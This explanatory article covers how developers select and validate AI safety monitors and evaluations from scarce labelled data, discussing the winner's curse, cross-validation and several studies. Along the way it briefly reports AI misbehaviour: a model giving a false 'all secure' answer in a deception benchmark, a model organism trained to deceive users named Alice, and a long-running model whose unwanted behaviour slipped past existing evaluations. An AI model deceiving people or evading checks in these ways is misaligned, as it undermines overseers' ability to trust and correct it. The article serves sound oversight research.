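# Splitting Data to Select and Validate the Evaluations Behind AI Deployment Decisions

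## What does it mean to select and validate an evaluation?

An evaluation is a test procedure whose result people use as evidence about how an AI system will behave. A monitor scores an AI's outputs or internal activity for signs of misconduct while the AI runs. Developers rely on both when they decide whether to release a system, and they usually have several versions, called candidates, to choose from, such as the same monitor with different sets of instructions.

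A developer normally compares candidate evaluations on labelled cases: transcripts, models or deployments for which somebody already knows the true answer. The developer runs every candidate on these cases and counts how often each one is right. Selection means choosing a candidate because of its score on labelled cases. Validation means estimating how good the chosen candidate is, in order to decide whether to rely on it. Both steps draw on the same small stock of labelled cases. Statisticians have worked on this kind of shortage for almost a century, mainly through data splitting, using one part of the data for one job and keeping the rest for another.

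### Grading a model and grading an evaluation

Data splitting is most familiar from model training. The developer of a spam filter, for example, trains it on some emails and tests it on others. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes the common three-way split, in which developers fit the model's parameters on training data, use validation data to make choices such as when to stop training, and leave the test set untouched until the model is final.

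Grading an evaluation is separate from grading the AI system it evaluates. When a monitor reviews the complete transcript of an AI agent's actions, for example, the only open question is whether the monitor flags it. A developer could train and test the agent with great care and still not know how much the monitor misses. Errors in an evaluation can also have wider consequences than errors in a single product, such as a spam filter, because a weak evaluation can give false reassurance about every system a developer runs it on.

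In machine learning, a "validation set" is often the data people use to choose between versions of a model. Baygin and colleagues warn that "validation" has several meanings, and that data used to make a choice remain development data whatever they are called. Validating an evaluation means checking the one that was selected, and does not include the selection itself.

Researchers can also grade an evaluation by examining what it measures. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two outside coders rate eleven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on eight properties. None of the benchmarks scored whether a model's output helps a user to check it. An audit like this finds gaps in coverage, but a developer needs labelled cases to estimate how many bad transcripts a monitor will miss.

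### A running example

Suppose a developer wants to release a new AI agent with a monitor watching it. The developer has 20 finished candidate monitors and 200 labelled bad transcripts, in which 8 earlier models misbehaved. It will deploy the agent only if the chosen monitor catches at least 80% of bad transcripts. The numbers are invented, but the set-up resembles what researchers do.

A monitor of this kind gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. Any monitor will catch every bad transcript if its threshold is low enough, but it will also send reviewers too many false alarms. The developer therefore sets each candidate's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary traffic, then compares catch rates, meaning the share of truly bad transcripts that each monitor flags. On a day with 100,000 ordinary transcripts, each candidate would send about 1,000 of them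 to reviewers. Ordinary transcripts are plentiful, so the developer can set the thresholds without using the 200 bad ones. To meet the 80% bar, a monitor must catch at least 160 of those 200, and each one changes its catch rate by half a percentage point.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, use the same kind of measure with a looser false-alarm limit of 10%. They cap false alarms because whoever runs an AI agent can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small share of harmless traffic. They avoid F1, a popular score that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, because it depends on how common harmful transcripts are. Misuse is much rarer in the world than in a misuse benchmark, so an F1 score from the benchmark would not carry over to real traffic.

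Their results also show how much selection can matter. They compared 17 monitor configurations on tests that included prompt injection, an attack that hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random harmful transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, barely better than chance. Almost any sample of labelled cases would reveal a gap that large. The developer in the example would face a harder choice among twenty variants of one decent design, which are much more difficult to tell apart.

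### Where labelled cases come from, and why they are few

Human review is the obvious source of labels, but reading transcripts and marking the bad ones is slow, and people dispute the right label for some kinds of misconduct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack cases they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. One of their examples comes from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility that has been breached, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and included stage directions describing its posture and steady voice. MASK counts this answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed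 the scene was real, and think it may have been writing fiction. If they are right, a deception monitor that doesn't flag this transcript is correct but would be scored as wrong.

Past incidents are more realistic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. It built new evaluations from those failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. To grade the new monitoring, it replayed "a small set" of the deployment environments in which the model had misbehaved. A company with working safeguards has few such incidents to replay. The model also does not always repeat the same misconduct, so an environment that once produced a bad transcript may produce a harmless one the next time.

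Researchers can also create cases by training a model to have a known fault, then grading detection methods on it. Such a model is called a model organism. Its fault may not be the kind that the detection methods are meant to find. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. They think the model is probably acting on reflex, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector might catch this kind of reflex but miss planned deception, or the reverse.

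Scripted transcripts are the easiest to produce. Pramod and colleagues generated about 6,200 labelled transcripts by having a language model play both the agent and its tools, following recipes that fixed the harmful goal in advance. They add that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, because real adversaries can always be more inventive. A developer can therefore have thousands of labelled cases, but it will have far fewer that resemble the misconduct it fears and have labels it would defend.

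### Which candidate, how good, and whether to deploy

The developer has three decisions to make, and they ask different things of the data.

A developer deciding which monitor to use only needs the candidates in the right order. If every monitor's score were ten points too high, the developer would still choose the best one. Arlot and Celisse (2010) likewise explain in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that selecting a statistical model depends on correctly ordering the candidates near the top. They cite a 1992 study by Breiman and Spector in which the method that estimated the models' errors most accurately was not the best at choosing among them.

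To decide how good the candidate is, we need to know its actual level of performance. If the score is ten points too high, a monitor with a true catch rate of 72% would show 82% and wrongly pass the bar. Selection itself tends to push the best-scoring candidate's score above its true quality, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Even with a sound catch rate, deciding whether to deploy based on the monitor's results requires further judgement, because the new agent may have different tools and users from the 8 earlier models. A difference between the cases used to grade a candidate and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a medical example in which two hospital systems contain an identical model. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies before it recommends anything.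 No test of the model alone can distinguish the two systems, although they behave differently with patients. A monitor's score likewise depends on the conditions in which the developer obtained it.

The severity of the misses also matters. A detector with a catch rate of 80% misses one bad transcript in five, and the rate doesn't show whether those misses are trivial or catastrophic. When OpenAI replayed its incidents, the new safeguards still missed some misconduct. The company judged all of the misses to be of low severity and restored limited access under continued monitoring. That decision depended as much on severity and the limits to access as on any rate. Smith and colleagues point out that a developer also needs proof that a detector works before taking a costly step based on its output, such as pausing a deployment.

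A developer can sensibly conclude that one monitor is the best of the 20, that it catches about 75% of bad transcripts, and that the release should wait.

### Held-out sets, cross-validation, full-data use and fresh data

A held-out set consists of labelled cases that the developer sets aside before selection and uses only for validation. Because these cases play no part in selection, the winner cannot have been chosen for lucky results on them. Their number matters more than their percentage, and Baygin and colleagues ask researchers to report both. In their constructed example, a 15% hold-out contains only 18 cases, of which about three should be positive. An unlucky draw may contain only one positive case, and a model could then score 94.4% with almost no evidence that it can find positives.

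Cross-validation uses every case on both sides of the split. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts of 40 transcripts, works on four of them, grades on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been used for grading once, and averages the five results. For a model, the work on the four parts is training. The 20 monitors need no training, so cross-validating any one of them would give its catch rate on all 200 transcripts. The developer can instead cross-validate the choice of monitor by picking a winner on 160 transcripts, grading that winner on the other 40, and doing this five times. Different rounds may produce different winners, so the average describes the developer's method of choosing more than it describes any single monitor.

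In full-data use, the developer uses every labelled case both to select an evaluation and to validate it. The developer may report the selected evaluation's score unchanged, or correct it to account for using the same cases in selection.

Fresh data are labelled cases that the developer collects after selection. They may come from a new model or a new kind of task, whereas held-out transcripts come from the same 8 models as the rest of the data, and probably from the same reviewers and months. In *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?*, Faraway (2016) grants that the true test of a model comes with genuinely new data, a point he credits to a 1991 note by Hirsch. He then turns to what analysts can do with the data they already have.

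### How the practice of splitting arose

Arlot and Celisse trace the hold-out method to psychology and to a 1931 paper by Larson, who noticed that fitting a prediction rule and judging it on the same data gives too favourable a result. In 1974 and 1975, Stone, Allen and Geisser independently arrived at leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one case at a time.

Until the early 1970s, people had split data only to estimate how well a rule would predict. The idea of splitting data to choose between rules appeared in 1973 and 1974, and Stone was the first to study leave-one-out for that purpose. He faced the same problem as the developer of the 20 monitors. In his simulations, the winning rule's cross-validation score was a biased estimate of how well that rule would do, because he had used the same data to pick it. His remedy, which he called the "double cross", was to run a second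 round of cross-validation around the whole selection procedure.

Faraway refers readers to Stone's 1974 paper for the early history of data splitting, and lists later proposals for three-way splits by Mosteller and Tukey (1977), Miller (1990), and Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2008). One part is used to select the form of a model, another to estimate its parameters, and the last to validate it. Faraway was writing about statistical models for prediction. A finished monitor has no parameters left to estimate, so two parts are enough. If the developer also adjusted a monitor's instructions until it did better on labelled cases, each adjustment would in effect create another candidate, and those cases would belong in the selection part.

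### Three strategies for the 200 transcripts

The developer in the example could proceed in any of these ways.

| Strategy | Cases for selection | Cases for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 100 of the 200 transcripts | The other 100, as a held-out set |
| Full-data use | All 200 | The same 200, with or without a correction |
| Fresh data | All 200 | New bad transcripts, collected and labelled after the choice |

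The candidates, the 1% budget and the 80% bar are the same throughout. Under the split, the winner has to catch 80 of the 100 held-out transcripts. Under full-data use without a correction, it has to catch 160 of 200. With fresh data, the count depends on how many new cases the developer can find. A developer that splits the data must also choose the unit of splitting, which is what it keeps whole when dividing the data. It could assign individual transcripts at random, so that each of the 8 models probably appears on both sides, or it could keep each model's transcripts together and put four models on each side.

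## How far does a score mislead when the same data chose the winner?

An example with two monitors shows how the winner's curse arises under full-data use. Suppose each monitor truly catches 80% of bad transcripts, but sampling luck gives each a score of either 77% or 83% with equal probability. Each monitor's score is right on average, but the developer picks the monitor with the higher score. At least one monitor scores 83% in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and both score 77% in the fourth. The winner's score therefore averages 81.5%, while its true catch rate is still 80%.

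Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. They showed that a decision maker should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. If several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated its costs. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, points out that the decision itself may be sound. A developer loses nothing by picking the higher-scoring of two identical monitors, but reporting 81.5% as the catch rate would be a mistake.

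### Twenty equally good monitors

A monitor's score is its true catch rate plus an error that depends on which transcripts are in the sample. The typical size of this error is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n transcripts. For a monitor that catches 80% and is graded on 200 transcripts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points.

If all 20 monitors truly catch 80%, only the errors separate them, and the winner is the monitor with the largest one. A single monitor has about a 16% chance of scoring more than one standard error above its true rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the 20 does so is 0.84 to the power of 20, or about 3%. The average result follows from a simple formula:

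expected overstatement = standard error × κ

Here κ (kappa) is the average value of the highest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where K is the number of candidates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's values for up to 10 candidates. The table extends them to 20 and 30 candidates and applies them to monitors that all catch 80%.

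| Candidates | κ | Overstatement on 200 transcripts | Overstatement on 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.8 | 8.2 |

The best of the 20 monitors therefore appears to catch about 85.3% of bad transcripts when the developer grades the monitors on all 200, and about 87.5% when it uses only 100. The exact values are a few tenths of a point lower, because the normal curve slightly exaggerates high scores at an 80% catch rate. But the formula treats the transcripts as independent, and if transcripts from the same model resemble one another, the true standard error is larger.

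Doubling the candidates from 10 to 20 adds less than a point, but halving the transcripts adds more than two. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn against a common shortcut for κ, √(2 ln K), which is accurate only for very large pools. For 20 candidates it gives 2.45, while the correct value is 1.87.

An error of five points can easily change the developer's decision. Suppose all 20 monitors truly catch 76%, so none should pass the 80% bar. A single monitor chosen in advance would still pass about 11% of the time, by catching at least 160 of the 200 transcripts. The best of the 20 would pass about 89% of the time if their errors were independent.

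### Monitors graded on the same transcripts

In practice the errors aren't independent, because the developer grades every monitor on the same 200 transcripts. If the sample happens to contain many blatant cases, all the scores rise together and no monitor gains an advantage. If the scores in the two-monitor example always moved together, both monitors would show 83% or both would show 77%, so the winner would average 80% and the overstatement would disappear. Smith and Winkler expected shared errors to be common in business decisions too. Different plans for developing an oil field, for example, may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there.

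Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two monitors. The part of the error that all monitors share accounts for a fraction ρ of its variance, and the part specific to each monitor accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ. Only the specific part affects who wins, so the formula becomes:

expected overstatement = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × κ

If the monitors' results have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement is half what it would be if they were unrelated. The winner of 20 monitors that each truly catch 80% would then appear to catch about 82.6% on 200 transcripts, or 83.7% on 100. A developer can estimate the correlation by counting the transcripts on which two monitors disagree. Two of these monitors would disagree on about 64 of the 200 transcripts if their results were unrelated, but on only about 16 at a correlation of 0.75. Twenty variants of one design probably agree often,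 so the smaller overstatement is more realistic for this developer.

But the shared error remains. At a correlation of 0.75, its standard deviation is about 2.4 points, so all the scores could easily be two points too high or too low together. Comparing the monitors with each other would not reveal this.

### When some monitors really are better

The overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good. If one monitor is far better than the rest, it will nearly always win, and its score will be about right on average. But the average overstatement is never negative, as Ben-Haim shows with a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best monitor's score, and the winner's true catch rate is no higher than the best monitor's. The winner's overstatement is therefore at least as large as the error in the best monitor's score, which averages zero. The proof assumes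 only that each score is unbiased before selection.

Real differences between the options reduce the overstatement, but they have to be fairly large to help much. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were equally spaced. When neighbouring options are one standard error apart, the winner's score overstates its true value by 0.54 standard errors on average, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal, and the truly best option wins 73% of the time. At a gap of two standard errors, the overstatement is still 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error in their 2006 paper. The original figure for a gap of one standard error was 0.22.

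Hu and Tang give a formula for a whole pool of candidates. They assume that the candidates' true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the specific errors have standard deviation e. The measured scores then vary more than the true qualities do, and the share of their variance that is real is:

h = s²/(s² + e²)

On average, a fraction h of the winner's lead over the pool's average is real. The rest is overstatement:

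expected overstatement = (1 − h) × √(s² + e²) × κ

If the candidates are all equal, s is zero and the new formula reduces to the earlier one. The table below applies the new formula to 20 monitors graded on 200 transcripts with a correlation of 0.75, which makes e about 1.4 points.

| Standard deviation of true catch rates | Share of variance that is real | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real lead | Overstatement |
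|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 2.6 points | 0 points | 2.6 points |
| 1.4 | 50% | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

In the middle row, if the monitors truly catch 80% on average, the winner appears to catch 83.7% but really catches 81.9%. The developer does not know the true spread, but could estimate it by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the 20 scores, and then use the estimate to mark down the winner's score.

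All of this assumes that every candidate's score is equally noisy. If some scores are noisier than others, the candidate with the highest score may also be the wrong choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that explains Smith and Winkler's result, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is reliably labelled as holding 50 coins. The other nine each hold 45, but their unreliable labels range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the reliably labelled box. A developer could make the same mistake by choosing the highest-scoring monitor after grading some monitors on 200 transcripts and others on 20.

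### Keeping a change only if it beats the current version

Developers often improve a monitor step by step, trying new instructions and keeping them if they score higher than the current version. Hu and Tang study AI systems that improve themselves this way, and call the current version the incumbent. This procedure can produce a winner's curse even when it compares only one candidate with the incumbent.

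Suppose the new version is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the measured difference. The measured difference is right on average over all possible tests, but the developer keeps the new version only when the error is large enough to make it look better than the incumbent. That happens about 16% of the time, and the average error in those cases is 1.53 standard errors. For two monitors graded on 200 transcripts with a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference is 2 points. If a change lowers the catch rate by 2 points, then in the cases where the developer accepts it, it will appear on average to raise the catch rate by about 1 point.

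These mistakes can accumulate. Hu and Tang show that if every proposed change is slightly harmful and each round uses a new sample, performance falls steadily even though every accepted change shows a measured gain.

### Experiments with models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested their formulas on small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model received its current instructions and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The system scored the new versions on a selection set of 16 to 256 items, reused in every round, and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

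In exploratory runs, every candidate was also scored on the held-out items. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the best candidate's lead over its round's average was real. The formula for h predicted this share with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and several sizes of selection set. This supports the noise model, but the formula's inputs came from the same held-out data, so it does not show that a developer could have predicted the overstatement in advance.

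A stricter test took the candidates' expected quality from separate pilot runs and covered 72 changes that the loops accepted in their first round. With 16 items, the measured gains were 9.1 points too high on average, and the model had predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the average overstatement was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against 1.3. Hu and Tang claim only that the predictions agree on average, and individual settings matched less well. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, although that comparison rests on only four changes.

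They also ran a pre-registered study, writing down their hypotheses before the first run. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each version. After 20 rounds with 16 selection items, the score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller of two models gained 24.2 points with 256 items and 13.7 with 16. It made no clear difference on GSM8K.

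The developer's 200 transcripts are closest in number to the 256-item runs. The gap of a few points in those runs is similar to the 2.6 points expected for 20 equal monitors at a correlation of 0.75. The comparison is loose, because a loop could test up to 80 candidates over its 20 rounds. The tasks were also harmless and had clear right answers, and Hu and Tang did not study agents.

The problem remained when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started with good instructions. The first four runs with 16 items showed average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. GEPA, an existing tool for improving a model's instructions, showed the same pattern. With 16 validation items, its score on Banking77 rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

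Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA had used the validation items to build its pool of candidates before it chose the winner. If the developer had refined each of its 20 monitors on the 200 transcripts before comparing them, the winner's score would also be overstated by more than the formula predicts, because the formula doesn't count the rejected versions.

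Splitting the selection set did not help the loops find better instructions. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the current one on the other half. With 16 items, loops using this rule finished 1.6 points below those that kept the best scorer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Held-out items were more useful for measuring progress. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the measured gain. For loops with 16 selection items, it reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points.

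### Filtering cases before measuring them

Researchers can run into the winner's curse without choosing a single winner, for example when they discard weak cases and average the rest. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* when they measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a factor that influenced its answer. Their score, capped at 1, is the share of responses that give a particular answer and mention the factor, divided by the factor's estimated effect on how often the model gives that answer. They include a factor only if its estimated effect is above 8 percentage points, because the score is too noisy for smaller effects.

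Using the same responses for the filter and the score would bias the score downwards. Suppose a factor's true effect is exactly 8 points, and 4% of responses give the answer and mention the factor, so the true score is 4/8, or 0.5. The factor passes the filter only when its effect is overestimated. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the estimates that pass average nearly 10 points, and the score falls to a little over 0.4. In this case the winner's curse makes monitoring look worse than it is, because the score is divided by the inflated estimate.

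Bürger and colleagues remove the selection bias completely by sampling two independent batches of responses, using one only to decide which factors to include and the other only to calculate the score. Two smaller biases remain. The average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages, though this error shrinks as the batch grows. Capping the score at 1 also lowers its average when the true score is close to 1.

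This method doubles the number of responses Bürger and colleagues need, and each score uses only half of them. They could generate the second batch by running the model again, but the developer cannot produce another 200 genuine bad transcripts on demand. Any independent batch it uses now must come from the 200 it already has.

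## What does setting data aside cost, and when does using everything win?

If the developer sets aside 100 of its 200 transcripts, it has to choose among the 20 monitors using only the other 100. The scores become noisier, so it will pick an inferior monitor more often. The developer can then score its chosen monitor fairly on the held-out transcripts, but that monitor will tend to be slightly worse than the one it would have chosen using all 200.

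The size of this loss depends on how much the monitors differ. Suppose their true catch rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of them lie between 75% and 85%. The best of the 20 would catch about 89.3% on average. The formula for a pool of candidates in the previous section also gives the winner's real lead over the average monitor:

real lead = s²/√(s² + e²) × κ

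As before, the spread s is 5 points and κ is 1.87. The standard error e is 2.8 points on 200 transcripts and 4 points on 100. If the monitors' errors are independent, the selected monitor's true catch rate is about 88.1% when all 200 transcripts are used for selection and about 87.3% when only 100 are used. Splitting the data therefore lowers the catch rate by 0.8 points. The table gives results for other spreads.

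| Standard deviation of true catch rates | True catch rate when selecting on 200 | True catch rate when selecting on 100 | Cost of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 94.1% | 93.4% | 0.7 |

Setting data aside loses less than one point at every spread. Picking the wrong monitor does little harm when the monitors are nearly equal, and even 100 transcripts are usually enough to find a good one when they differ a lot. If the monitors' errors are correlated at 0.75, the loss at a spread of 5 points falls to 0.3 points.

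In return, the developer gets a held-out score that is right on average. If the developer used all the data without a correction, the winner would appear to catch 90.7%, which is 2.6 points too high. But the held-out score has a standard error of 3.3 points on 100 transcripts, so a single result can easily be off by more than the 2.6-point bias it removes.

### Selection, estimation and reuse

Faraway analyzed a similar tradeoff for an analyst who uses data to choose the form of a statistical model, estimates its parameters, and then predicts new cases with a stated range of uncertainty. He graded the predictions with the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. If two models predict the same average, the one with the narrower range scores worse when the outcome falls far from that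 average. Analysts who choose and fit a model on the same data risk this penalty because they tend to report ranges that are too narrow.

Faraway divides the analyst's expected loss into four parts:

expected loss = best possible loss + selection cost + estimation cost + reuse cost

The best possible loss is the loss that remains when the best available model is fitted to unlimited data. Selection cost is the extra loss from sometimes choosing an inferior model, even with unlimited data to fit it. Estimation cost is the extra loss from fitting the chosen model to a limited number of cases. Faraway defines reuse cost as the difference in loss between fitting that model to the data used to select it and fitting it to a new sample of the same size.

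Splitting raises the selection and estimation costs because the analyst does each job with fewer cases. Faraway argues that both increases are limited and easy to understand because the smaller sample is their only cause. The increase in estimation cost typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. The selection cost rises little when several models are almost as good as the best one, and most when the only good model is hard to find. These limits don't hold when there are many variables and few cases, because half the data may then be too little to select or fit any model.

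The reuse cost averages zero when the data are split, because the cases used for fitting played no part in selecting the model. When all the data are used for both steps, the cost depends on a complicated relationship between how the analyst chose the model and how they fit it, and there is no known bound on its size. An early draft of Faraway's paper described the possible losses as "unlimited", while the published version calls them large and very difficult to anticipate. Avoiding needlessly complex models lowers the selection and estimation costs but does not remove the reuse cost.

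### Four simulations

There is little useful theory for small samples, so Faraway compared the strategies by simulation, running every combination of settings 4,000 times. The samples had 60 cases when the task was choosing predictors, and 18 or 48 in the other three simulations. In the plain split, the analyst selected a model on one part of the data and fitted it on the other.

| Simulation | What the data decided | Full-data use against a plain split |
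|---|---|---|
| Transforming the outcome | Which of 5 transformations to apply | Full-data use won in every setting |
| Choosing predictors | Which of 5 or 15 variables to keep | Full-data use won in every setting, mostly by a small margin |
| Removing outliers | Which extreme cases to delete | The split won with 48 cases and frequent extreme values; full-data use won when errors followed a normal distribution |
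| Yes-or-no outcomes | Which of up to 5 variables to keep | With several variables, the split won if they truly mattered; full-data use won if they didn't, or if there was only one |

Reuse cost explains much of this pattern. It was minimal when the analyst used the data to choose among five transformations, but it could be a significant share of the loss when the analyst used the data to choose predictors, and it was the largest part when the analyst used the data to decide which cases to delete. Faraway also reran the predictor simulation with extra candidate terms, such as squares of the variables, none of which belonged in the true model. Splitting then tended to do better than using all the data, particularly as the number of possible models grew.

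He also tested a hybrid, "Split Analysis, Full Estimate" (SAFE), in which the analyst selects a model on one part of the data and then fits it on all the data. Reusing data causes some loss, but fitting on the full sample reduces the loss from estimating on less data. When the task was to transform the outcome or choose predictors, SAFE beat the plain split in every setting. When choosing predictors, it also often beat using all the data for both steps.

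Faraway concludes that splitting is better for prediction except in specific circumstances, and that SAFE is the best way to do it. His simulations don't fully support this, since using the full data beat the plain split throughout two of the four. He argues that simulations understate the value of splitting because they can't imitate human judgement, which greatly increases the number of models an analyst implicitly considers. The rerun with extra terms supports this argument, but he did not test human judgement itself.

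His recommendations are more cautious. He suggests using all the data when the choice is simple and there are few options, when the models have many parameters relative to the number of cases, and in designed experiments, where analysts often have little choice of model. He prefers a split, with SAFE for the final fit, when the analyst has no fixed model in mind and plans to search for one using plots and tests. An analyst who starts with a split and finds the parts too small can still use all the data, but one who has already looked at all the data cannot switch to a split.

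### What carries over to monitors

Faraway studied prediction models, so applying his results to evaluations is an inference. The monitors need no fitting, so only selection cost applies directly. It is the fraction of a point lost by choosing a monitor on fewer transcripts. The closest counterparts to estimation cost and reuse cost are, respectively, the extra noise in a catch rate measured on 100 transcripts instead of 200 and the overstatement caused by the winner's curse.

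The developer can estimate its reuse cost because it has a fixed list of 20 candidates and takes the highest scorer. By Faraway's criteria, a simple choice from a short list favours using all the data. But if engineers had spent a month reading the 200 transcripts and rewriting the monitors' instructions, nobody could count the versions they had considered and dropped, and the same criteria would favour a split.

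SAFE is meant for models that improve when the analyst fits them on more data, and it doesn't transfer well to choosing a monitor. The developer would choose a monitor on 100 transcripts, then report its catch rate on all 200. In the example with a 5-point spread, the winner's score is about 4.7 points too high on the half used to select it and right on average on the other half, so the combined score would be 2.3 points too high. Choosing and scoring on all 200 transcripts overstates the catch rate by only slightly more, 2.6 points, and finds a better monitor.

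Faraway also limits his recommendations to independent observations, which transcripts from only 8 models may not be.

### Grading a procedure that needs data itself

Some procedures, unlike a finished monitor, use data to reach their answers, so a split leaves them with less. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) studies this problem at Amazon. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with a group that doesn't see it. A launch rule specifies which results lead to a launch, such as only those where the estimated benefit is positive and statistically significant. The best launch rule is hard to identify because nobody observes a feature's true effect.

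Their method divides the users in each past test into two parts, one for the rule's decision and the other for an independent estimate of the feature's effect. Averaging over many tests shows how much value the rule's launches bring. However, the rule uses only some of the users in each test, so the average reflects its performance with noisier estimates than it would normally have.

Kessler and colleagues give two examples in which the features' true effects vary as much as the noise in the full-data estimates. In one, they compare raw estimates with estimates shrunk towards zero to allow for noise. With all the data, shrinking reduces the mean squared error by 50%. Halving the data doubles the variance of the noise, and shrinking helps more when estimates are noisier, so the reduction with an equal split is 66%.

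In the other example, a company that launches whenever the shrunken estimate is positive gains 160% more value than one that waits for statistical significance. With an equal split, the gain appears to be 260%, because noisier estimates make the significance test too hard to pass. In both examples, the better method still wins under the split, but the size of its advantage is wrong, and a company needs that size to decide whether a new method is worth adopting.

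Giving the rule a larger share of each test's data reduces this bias but leaves fewer users for measuring the outcome, so the results vary more. In the main simulation of 5,000 tests, total error was lowest when the rule received more than half of the data. Repeating the random split and averaging the results also helped, but more than 30 repetitions added little because each one rearranges the same users. Adding new tests kept reducing the variance. The confidence intervals worked well with thousands of tests. Kessler and colleagues advise caution with far fewer, and suggest that simulation may then be a better way to compare rules.

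The developer would face the same bias if it evaluated its method for choosing a monitor. Picking the highest scorer yields an 87.3% monitor with 100 transcripts and an 88.1% monitor with 200, so a split slightly understates what the method could achieve with all the data. The developer also makes this choice only once, so it cannot average over thousands of past choices.

### The medical case against split samples

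Medical researchers often split their data to check models that predict, for example, whether a cancer will return, though many medical statisticians think this practice should stop. A systematic review, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, found that 54 of 119 studies had split their data, using 69% of it on average to develop the model.

In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg (2018) calls for an end to random splits. He considers them harmless but inefficient in very large datasets. With more than 100,000 events, such as heart attacks, and fewer than 100 predictors, a model's score on its own training data is barely inflated, and researchers would learn more by checking how its performance varies between medical practices. He thinks splits are misleading in small datasets. One leukaemia study kept 10 of its 54 patients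 for validation. Three of the 10 relapsed, and the model put exactly those three in its high-risk group. Steyerberg simulated validations of this size and found that a model with a true AUC of 0.8 would separate the patients perfectly 15% of the time.

He also describes the Mammaprint, a 70-gene test for breast cancer. The first paper on it used 78 patients for development and 19 for validation, and reported that women the test classed as high-risk were 18 times as likely to have a bad outcome. This relative risk was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial of 6,693, so holding out 19 patients had not prevented a gross exaggeration.

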